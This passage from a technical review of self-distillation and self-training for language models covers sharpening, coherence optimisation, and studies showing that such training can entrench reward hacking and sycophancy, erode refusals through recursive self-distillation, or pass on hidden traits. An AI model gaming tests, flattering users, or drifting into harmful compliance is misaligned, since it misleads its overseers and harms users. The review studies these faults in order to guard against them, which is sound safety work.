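This rating can be useful even though the model already writes according to these probabilities, because writing one token at a time can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to method A and a solution with a probability of at most 0.18, whereas the best solution with method B has a probability of 0.36. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently every time.

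Training can store the result of this search in the weights. In the simpler of two methods, the model samples $N$ answers to each prompt, and is fine-tuned on the one it rates highest. Training only needs to raise the probability of the best answer above one half. Each token of that answer is then the most likely next token, so choosing the most likely token at each step will produce it.

The other method keeps the RLHF objective but uses this rating as the reward. Its ideal solution is

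$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{1+k}$$

where $k$ sets how hard training pushes. In the refusal example, the model refuses 90% of the time with the safety principles in view. At $k = 1$, sharpening raises this to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99%. This is one way for a student to do better than its original teacher. Without the principles, the model complies 70% of the time, and the same procedure raises that to 84%.

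Sharpening therefore helps only if the answers the model rates highest are better than the ones it usually writes. This can vary from question to question. He et al. found that training on a model's own confidence strengthened its existing preference on each problem, whether that preference was right or wrong. Training that reinforced a mistake on one problem could still correct the answer to another.

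Sampling also has to find the highest-rated answer in the first place. If that answer has a probability of 10%, a batch of 50 samples will contain it more than 99% of the time. If its probability is 0.1%, the batch will contain it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

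where $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. A few hard prompts can dominate the coefficient. If the best answer has a probability of one half on 99 prompts and one in ten thousand on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 102, compared with 2 without the hard prompt.

In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which it may fail. Halving this share takes about four times as many samples. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ answers comes close to this limit. Methods that adjust the number of samples to each prompt or deliberately explore unusual answers can do better in some cases.

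The coverage condition concerns the probability the model gives to $y^*$, the answer it rates highest, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the capital of Australia has excellent coverage, and sharpening will quickly make it certain of the wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat random sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. Fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini on such answers raised its accuracy on competition maths by 19% relative to the original model's step-by-step answers, but by only 2% on school maths. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. More samples sometimes made the answers worse. One cause was that a weak starting model's probabilities were a poor guide to answer quality. Another was that every extra token lowers an answer's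 probability, so the method favoured short answers that skipped useful reasoning.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model needs a starting accuracy of at least about 30% for unsupervised self-training to help much. On a set of logic puzzles, this training raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the four-billion-parameter version improved by 31% relative to its starting score. The threshold comes from a few models on one kind of puzzle, so it may well be different for other tasks.

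### Coherence across different questions

Neither theory so far explains methods such as internal coherence maximisation, which look for answers to many different questions that fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define coherence more broadly than Mohri and colleagues, as how well a model can predict a whole set of answers. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to $n$ questions, it is

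$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_0\big(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}\big)$$

Each answer is scored by its probability given the earlier ones, so the sum is the logarithm of their joint probability.

One example asks which sauces people put on burgers and on fries. By the model's estimate, 30% of people use mayonnaise for both. The rest never use it, and they split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Taken separately, mustard is a likelier burger sauce than mayonnaise (35% against 30%), and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But only 17.5% of people use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers.

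Coherence also measures how far a set of answers can be compressed. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to describe, a standard result in coding theory. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair 2.51. Choosing coherent answers is therefore a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated explanations so that a model doesn't just memorise its training examples.

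This link gives a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose a developer has $N$ questions with known answers, drawn at random from a larger collection. They choose the set of answers that best balances accuracy on those questions against the number of bits the whole set takes to describe. If the true answers to the whole collection take $L$ bits under the pretrained model, then with probability $1-\delta$,

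$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With 10,000 known answers, $L = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the accuracy is at least 80%. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the guarantee drops to 37%. With only 100 known answers, the formula gives a negative number even for $L = 100$, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is strongest when the truth is easy to describe, so its strength depends on how closely the model's predictions match reality. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best model to use is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available because it was trained on the most data.

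The paper acknowledges that its theorem is about maximising a lower limit on accuracy, and that a method with the best lower limit may still lose to others on typical problems. It does not compare coherence with other forms of regularisation experimentally. The theorem also includes a term for accuracy on known answers, which the label-free methods leave out. The paper's explanation for why coherence alone might be enough is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument that assumes the pretrained model has already learned what the labels would have taught it.

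This can work even if the model gets some questions wrong, but the true answers, taken together, must fit its predictions better than a typical set of answers it would produce. If they don't, the search may settle on a set that is coherent but false.

A search can also converge on a style. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 science questions and four emotional ones, each time with its other answers in view. It eventually described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they picked the set-up where this effect was clearest.

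In a more ordinary test, a small Llama model used the same kind of search on school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, but finding that round requires an answer key.

### What the theorems assume about values

These results all compare a model with some ideal, but none of them shows that the ideal is good. In the projection theorem, the ideal can be any coherent model. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time on one wording and 40% on another, and projection makes it refuse 60% of the time on both. This brings it closer both to a model that always refuses (total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32) and to one that never refuses (from 0.80 to 0.72).

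Sharpening assumes that the behaviour the model rates highest is also the best. A developer can make this assumption more plausible by putting good principles in the prompt, but then the developer has chosen the values.

What counts as coherent depends on the values of the model that computes the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest using an already aligned model, since it would assign deceptive behaviour a low probability and therefore a low score. This could spread good behaviour from some situations to others, but it requires a model that is already aligned. They also warn that a slight mismatch between that model's preferences and the intended ones has only a modest effect on accuracy, but can have an arbitrarily large effect on alignment if training optimises too strongly for coherence.

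They also argue that coherence can improve moral views. For example, they say people came to see slavery as wrong partly because it contradicted the idea of universal human rights. But a society could also have removed that contradiction by giving up universal rights. Coherence shows that two beliefs conflict, and it favours whichever resolution is already more natural for the model.

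## How self-training can entrench or create faults

In recent experiments, training models on their own answers made some of their existing faults more common. It also led models that had handled every training request safely to answer harmful requests.

### Models that start with a known fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models a fault on purpose and measured what consistency training did to it. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned copies of each to have one of four faults:

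- **Reward hacking** is gaming a test instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that only returns the outputs the test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment** is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation** is reliance on an irrelevant clue. These models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".
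- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the assistant confirmed it. The models went on to confirm wrong answers too.

Each faulty model then went through one of seven kinds of training. Two of these, BCT and ACT, train a model to produce the same text (BCT) or activations (ACT) for a prompt with a cue as for the clean prompt. In the other five, the model answered new prompts, the method selected or revised the answers, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on the result. They report 602 runs, although their tables list 682.

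| Fault | Rate before, % | Change, five answer-based methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT | Runs in which the fault fell, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25 |

The changes are in percentage points and are for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last column covers all methods and sizes, and a run with no change counts as one where the fault did not fall.

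The same training that removed most of the reward hacking made sycophancy worse. Some of the improvement under ACT and BCT may also come from damage to the models' general ability, since a model that can barely answer questions may stop gaming tests too. Those models scored 28% and 26% on the general knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, compared with about 52% after the other methods. The paper's averages for general ability are inconsistent with each other, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

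Results from small models were a poor guide to larger ones. In models with 70 billion parameters, the five answer-based methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models game tests more coherently, but they ran each 70-billion-parameter combination only once.

### Does selecting answers cause the harm?

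Several of these methods sample a few answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one the model finds most probable. Africa and Mani work out when this makes a fault more common. Let $S$ be the score and let $M$ equal 1 if an answer shows the fault. The share of faulty answers at each score is

$$\eta(s) = P(M=1 \mid S=s)$$

Picking the highest-scoring answer makes the fault less common if $\eta$ falls with the score and more common if $\eta$ rises with it. In the rising case, picking from a larger sample strengthens the effect.

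For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones, so it appears in 50% of answers overall. The best of three answers is a high-scoring one unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The rate among selected answers is therefore $0.875 \times 60\% + 0.125 \times 40\% = 57.5\%$. Choosing the best of more than three answers would raise the rate further, but never above 60%.

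The measured curves were mostly flat, with the share of faulty answers varying by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. Selection could therefore explain only small changes, but some of the observed changes were much larger. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers varied the number of answers to choose from. With one answer per prompt, which leaves nothing to select, reward hacking fell by 15% to 22%, depending on the method. With 16 answers, it fell by only 7% to 10%.

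Africa and Mani also ran a control in which the model trained on one of its own answers to each prompt, generated by always picking the most likely next token. The next table compares this with the other ways of producing training answers.

| Training answer | Change in reward hacking, points | Change in sycophancy, points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single answer (control) | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| The most probable of three answers | −2.8 | +4.2 |
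| The best of three according to a separate ranking model | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| An answer that stays the same in another format | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | +7.8 |
| An answer with the model's own score in front | −1.5 | +6.0 |
| The best answer according to an outside reward model | −6.2 | +1.5 |

Three of the five self-training methods reduced reward hacking less than the control did. For this fault, training on self-generated text at all seems to matter more than how the developer chooses it.

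The control left sycophancy almost unchanged while most of the other methods raised it, so Africa and Mani partly blame selection for the increase. But the two largest increases came from revising a draft and from adding a score, neither of which involves choosing between answers. Only one method's difference from the control was statistically significant. Most of the methods, unlike the control, also sampled their answers at random, which may account for some of the difference.

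Their other explanation is that consistency training weakens faults that take many forms and strengthens those that always look alike. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking varied from task to task. Answers from two sizes of Llama to the same prompts differed about ten times as much on the reward hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This fits the explanation, but the sycophancy prompts were all one kind of arithmetic problem, so the answers to them would have been more alike anyway.

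### Why earlier experiments reduced sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT, the same methods that increased it in Africa and Mani's experiments. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered the clean prompts well, whereas their own models were already sycophantic, so training copied the sycophancy.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Under the five answer-based methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had already been through RLHF. The average rise across all five models of this size was about 4 points, so nearly all of it came from the base version of Llama. The increase therefore looks less like a general rule, although some of the other models may already have been too sycophantic for the rate to rise much.

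The comparison doesn't include ACT or BCT, and the reply fits those methods less well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and doesn't include a user's answer that the model could agree with. Damage to the model could explain the increase instead, because a model that can no longer do the calculation can hardly correct a user who gets it wrong.

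The training also affected behaviour that the researchers had not tried to change. StrongREJECT scores how fully a model complies with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and individual scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, though the models still refused or failed to help in most cases.

### Safe models that became unsafe

In recursive self-distillation, each trained model becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang tested this on Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). They trained the models on 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially refused or answered safely.

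The teacher received each request with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like owls", while the student received only the request. Both roles used the current weights, so every update to the student also changed the teacher.

The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training raised Phi-4's compliance from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. "I like owls" had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%.

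On-policy training did less harm. Compliance reached 47% to 57% with the cue "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like owls". With "Do not help with my request", it fell or stayed about the same, so recursive training does not always make a model less safe.

The high figures come from close to the worst stage of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that produced too much broken text, then reported the stage with the most harmful behaviour on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped training earlier might see a smaller change.

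Developers are unlikely to train a model on harmful requests with the word "Excellent" as feedback, so another experiment used feedback from a simulated user. A smaller Qwen model played either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, with instructions to be positive and accept refusals. In on-policy training, it commented on each answer, for example by praising a refusal as clear and firm. In off-policy training, it said beforehand how it liked explanations to be presented. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training.

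This is closer to how a company might learn from its users' conversations. But the simulated user had to react positively to every answer, even unsafe ones, while real users might object to some unsafe answers.

The effect grew steadily with model size. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained six sizes of Qwen3 off-policy with "Excellent", compliance fell slightly at 0.6 billion parameters and rose by 64 points at 32 billion. Small models started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse, but that cannot explain why compliance fell in the smallest one. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to what is in their context, so each round of training has more to copy.

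Some entirely harmless training prompts can have the same effect.

### How small changes could build up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer, and that these changes accumulate with repeated training. As training went on, the model's predictions moved further from those of the original model, mostly at the start of the answer. Fu and colleagues had found that a safety instruction also has its largest effect there.

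A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the teacher moves. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a context adds $\delta = 0.5$ to its log-odds of complying. A student that matches a frozen teacher will comply 1.6% of the time, however long training continues. If that student becomes the next teacher and the context has the same effect again, the changes add up. After $n$ rounds, the compliance rate $p_n$ satisfies

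$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + n\delta$$

and after ten rounds it is 60%.

Two control experiments suggest that the moving teacher is responsible. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's safe answers, and it didn't rise when they used off-policy distillation with a frozen teacher.

But the calculation does not fully explain the result. Before training, adding "Excellent" or "I like owls" to a request left the models' compliance unchanged or lowered it. If each round repeated that first effect, the models would have stayed equally safe or become safer. Perhaps the cue first moves the model away from its usual opening words for a refusal, and compliance becomes more likely only after further rounds. The researchers call their account an initial hypothesis, and they do not yet know which cues cause the problem.

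If recursive training continues for long enough, the model stops writing usable text and may, for example, just repeat the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that generative models collapse when trained repeatedly on their own output. Hübotter and colleagues, and Shenfeld and colleagues, had also seen training break down when the teacher used the student's current weights. A developer would easily notice such a collapse, but the unsafe behaviour comes earlier, while the model still writes fluently, so waiting for signs of collapse would be too late.

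### Traits hidden in ordinary text

A student can also pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output in the wrong format. After fine-tuning on the numbers, a student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

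Harmful traits spread this way too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned on many other subjects, and used it as a teacher. It wrote number sequences, from which they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. A student trained on the teacher's reasoning about school maths problems did so for about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

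The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same weights or from models that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step $\Delta$. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated text. If it does this by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its step is proportional to $J^\top J \Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights. The two steps then satisfy

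$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J \Delta) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the text is about. In general it moves partly in the same direction, and so becomes slightly better at whatever the teacher had just learned. The proof covers only a small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student nearly always start from the same weights. If the teacher's context gives it an unwanted tendency, the student could learn it from the teacher's answers even if no reviewer would notice it in them. The same could happen if a developer reuses text written by an earlier, faulty version of the model.

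Progressive misalignment differs from subliminal learning, which needs a teacher that already has the trait. The teachers in the recursive experiments were safe at the start, and training on their first answers did no harm. The unsafe behaviour developed as the teacher changed.

Researchers still disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found less consistent results in open models, where some animal preferences did not transfer. Africa and Mani planned to include the effect as a fifth fault, but dropped it because fewer than five of their 25 attempts produced it. Their data contained only 50 examples, so this was a weak test. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic, and want more research on how models could learn more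 complex ones this way.

### Precautions against drift

The comparison between the two versions of Llama suggests that developers should correct known faults, especially sycophancy, before self-training. But it covers only one pair of models, and Shapira and colleagues showed that RLHF can itself increase sycophancy. Developers should therefore measure how often the model shows these faults on the prompts that will supply the training targets, whatever training it has already had.

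Adding a stronger model's answers to the training data may not be enough to correct a model's faults. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 25% to 2%.

A frozen teacher is the best-supported precaution against drift over many rounds, because it prevented the rise in compliance in off-policy training. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with only one cue and report no frozen-teacher test for on-policy training. Many of the on-policy methods that made models refuse more harmful requests used a frozen teacher, but their teachers also had a safety instruction, so their results don't show what would happen with an irrelevant cue.

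Updating the teacher during training can sometimes improve safety more than keeping it frozen. Liu and colleagues, who developed EOPSA, replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps while keeping a refusal instruction in the teacher's context. With this updated teacher, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 91.6% of harmful requests, compared with 83.5% with a frozen one, but its average reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

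Qin and colleagues' fastest-moving teacher made the student less safe than before training, though some of the measured harm may be broken text rather than unsafe answers, because they count invalid answers as successful attacks. They also tried a slower teacher, updated at each step by averaging in 1% of the student's weights. Compared with a frozen teacher, this raised the attack success rate by two points on one safety test and lowered it by about one point on another. Accuracy on multilingual maths problems fell from 74.0% to 69.4%. A moving teacher therefore does not always make a model less safe, but in both studies it made the model less capable.

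Mixing in harmless prompts gave little protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the training set at 20 prompts and varied how many were harmful, with "Excellent" as the cue:

| Harmful share of training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 75% | 88.3 | 48.6 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
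| 50% | 83.6 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 14.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

The figures are percentages of SORRY-Bench requests the model complied with. Only one of the twelve trained models became safer. In on-policy training, Phi-4 did worse with any of these mixtures than with harmful requests alone, although some training settings also differed. An attempt to screen out risky prompts protected Qwen3 but not Phi-4.

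Checking the teacher's context on the untrained model, for example by measuring its flip rate, still helps in choosing a context. But it cannot rule out drift, because "Excellent" would have passed a check for immediate harm. Reading the training answers cannot rule out drift either, since the first ones were all safe.

The remaining option is to test the student's safety repeatedly, using requests unlike those in the training set. Tests of general ability are a poor substitute, because the recursively trained models did as well as before on school maths and on following instructions while complying with most harmful requests. The safety tests should also use a model of the size the developer intends to release, since reward hacking and progressive misalignment were worse in larger models.

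Several other precautions seem reasonable but have not been tested against progressive misalignment. A developer could periodically reset the teacher to its starting weights, penalise the student for moving too far from the original model, or protect the first few tokens of refusals. It is unclear how much protection ordinary use requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether repeated self-distillation on useful tasks, such as coding, would also gradually weaken a model's refusals, but they have not yet tested this.

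## How much outside judgement is still needed

Self-distillation still relies on some outside judgement, even though nobody has to rank the model's answers. For example, OPSA, the refusal method from Fu and colleagues, uses no labels on answers, but it needs a harmful or harmless label on each of its 40,000 training requests.

### An inventory of outside inputs

The table shows where outside judgement enters each family of methods. The last two rows cover methods that train on answers written under opposite prompts and methods that train on users' replies to the model.

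| Method family | Source of the better condition | Choice of prompts | Check on the training signal | Measure of success | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | A prompt that researchers wrote | Ordinary text or task questions | Usually none | Contractors' preferences, answer keys | Pretrained at first, later post-trained |
| Refusal training | An instruction from researchers or GPT-5.5, or a written policy | Requests already labelled harmful or harmless | Llama Guard, in ThinkSafe and in OPSA's flip rate | Llama Guard and other classifiers | Post-trained |
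| Consistency training | Researchers' choice of which text is irrelevant | For jailbreaks, requests the model refuses when stated plainly | The same selection | Answer keys, sets of harmful requests | Mostly post-trained |
| Solutions and feedback | Reference solutions, demonstrations, error messages | Problems with known answers or tests | Tests of the model's attempts, in SDPO | Answer keys and tests | Post-trained |
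| Stated confidence | Agreement, a probe or a measured success rate | Mostly factual questions | From no labels to many thousands | Answer keys | Mostly post-trained |
| Agreement between answers | The model's own majority answer or consistent labels | Questions whose answers a program can compare | Voting thresholds and consistency rules | Answer keys, sometimes also used to choose checkpoints | Mostly post-trained |
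| Opposite prompts | Good and bad prompts that researchers wrote | Dialogues sorted by harmlessness and helpfulness | The model's own preferences | Human raters and GPT-4 | Pretrained, or fine-tuned on instructions |
| Users' replies | The users | Logged conversations, usually filtered for feedback | None | GPT-4 models and standard tests | Post-trained |

Self-distillation reduces the need for outside judgement mainly because one decision can cover many answers. A researcher who decides that a user's opinion is irrelevant to arithmetic has supplied the training signal for every arithmetic question, but a mistake in that decision also affects every question.

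Some outside judgement is easy to miss because it comes with a standard tool. Africa and Mani call consistency training largely label-free, yet one of their methods uses a separate ranking model and another uses a scoring rubric written for each task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier they use to filter answers limits the quality of ThinkSafe's training data.

The starting model is probably the largest uncounted source of outside judgement. ThinkSafe, for example, relies on earlier safety training, and if that training used human preferences, the self-distilled model still depends on them. RLHF may also explain why sycophancy rose in the base version of Llama but not in the instruction-tuned one.

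### Early methods with opposite prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tried to get preference labels without asking anyone to compare answers. They had a model continue the same conversation twice, once with a short prompt asking for a harmless response and once with a short prompt asking for a harmful one. They labelled the first response as better without checking either, trained a preference model on these pairs, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

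In one conversation, a user wanted to ruin someone's reputation. When the model answered twice with the same prompt, both answers helped the user, so any preference between them was mostly noise. Opposite prompts produced one answer that warned of the consequences and another that encouraged the user.

People compared the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCD with one trained by context distillation, on 200 examples per task, using pairs of scores that add up to 9. RLCD won clearly on helpfulness, by 5.73 to 3.27, but only tied on harmlessness, at 4.51 to 4.49. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answers on harmlessness 70% of the time, so an automatic judge alone would have given a much more favourable result. The preference model matched human choices on harmlessness only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

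Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, removed the separate preference model. Their method, DLMA, also generates answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ under a good prompt $c_+$ and a bad prompt $c_-$, then scores the pair with the model's own probabilities:

$$R = \log\frac{p_0(a_1 \mid c_+, x)}{p_0(a_1 \mid c_-, x)} - \log\frac{p_0(a_2 \mid c_+, x)}{p_0(a_2 \mid c_-, x)}$$

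Each term is like the implied reward in self-distillation, except that it compares the good prompt with a bad one rather than with no prompt. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time under the good prompt and 20% under the bad one, the first term is $\log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$ for refusing, the second is $\log(0.1/0.8) = -2.08$ for complying, and their difference $R$ is 3.58. DLMA then trains with a version of DPO in which the target gap between the two answers is larger when $R$ is larger.

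On a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model to one trained by context distillation in 42% of comparisons and preferred the other model in 15%. The rest were ties. It also preferred DLMA to DPO with human labels, by 45% to 34%. Against RLHF with human labels, DLMA led by 40% to 38%, which is better described as a tie, though the paper reports it as a win.

The score can't replace a general reward model. It matched human annotators' judgements on 79% of pairs the model wrote itself, but on only 51% of pairs from the original dataset.

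Most newer methods have dropped the bad prompt. On-policy methods also give a signal for every token the student writes, whereas RLCD and DLMA give one for each pair of answers. The newer methods usually start from models with extensive post-training, so beating plain context distillation on an early LLaMA model is weak evidence about what works now. A comparison with reinforcement learning from a good reward is more useful.

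### Comparisons with reward-based training

SDPO beat GRPO in most comparisons on science and tool use, but a program can check the answers to those tasks. For refusals, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, using a safety classifier to supply GRPO's reward. The failure rate, an average of the rates of harmful answers on three tests and needless refusals on a fourth, was 37.0% after GRPO and 29.7% after ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe took about three hours instead of 21, but its reasoning score was 1.7 points lower. With an added KL term, ThinkSafe's failure rate was 26.4%.

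In ThinkSafe's comparison with GRPO, the same kind of classifier that supplied GRPO's reward also chose ThinkSafe's training answers, so the result doesn't show that self-distillation can work without a judge. The experiment also covered only one small model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that plain self-distillation could do much worse than GRPO. They trained models that answer questions about images, and gave the teacher a written set of safety rules (a constitution). These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

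| Test | Untrained | Plain self-distillation | GRPO | COPSD | COPSD with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety win rate, BeaverTails-V | 50.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| Helpfulness win rate, BeaverTails-V | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.7 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| Safety in risky situations, SIUO | 68.9 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 81.4 |
| Safety, VLGuard | 70.4 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 86.3 |
| Compliance with safe requests, VLGuard | 95.0 | 96.6 | 51.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 |
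| Maths with images, MathVista | 74.8 | – | 57.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 |

All figures are percentages. The win rates compare each model with the untrained one, so 50 means no change.

Plain self-distillation matched GRPO's safety on BeaverTails-V but halved the helpfulness win rate. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, for example, the untrained model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive, while the trained model began by refusing. Wen and colleagues found that the constitution made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and argue that reverse KL amplified this. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain brought the helpfulness win rate back to 45.9% but removed almost all the safety gain.

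COPSD fine-tunes the teacher before distillation. Some of the training examples are answers the original model wrote with the constitution added to its prompt, and others come from stronger models that were also given the constitution. Judge models filter these answers, and the original model rewrites them in its own words. COPSD therefore preserves helpfulness partly by using more outside judgement. The original model's answers matter too, because leaving them out lowered the MathVista score from 72.7% to 64.6%.

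GRPO was still safer than COPSD on four of the six safety tests for this model, but it complied with only about half of the safe requests on VLGuard, which is a serious loss. Adding a reward to COPSD raised its safety on all six tests for Qwen3-VL-4B, but lowered it on all six for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on five for InternVL-3.5-8B. Using a reward therefore does not reliably improve on distillation alone.

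### Learning from users' replies

Users often reveal in their next message what was wrong with an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses that message as the teacher's context. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With this reply in its context, the teacher assigns a lower probability to the unnecessary words, and the student learns to leave them out.

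Four models were trained on 14,000 real conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but became slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B gained less when the conversations were not selected for feedback.

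These tests provide almost no evidence about safety. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no test of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA did not change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the results as a limited improvement in alignment, but the effect on refusals is unknown.

The personalisation experiments show the risk more clearly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. This is useful for writing style, but a user could also try to teach the model to flatter or give unsafe help. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt,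 which would bring back a developer's judgement.

### What developers do

Developers who have published accounts of their methods combine self-generated answers with other checks. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta used context distillation, in which they added a safety instruction to adversarial prompts, had the model answer them, and then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. They used a new answer only where a safety reward model scored it above the original one. They had trained that reward model on human preferences, so context distillation added to RLHF instead of replacing it.

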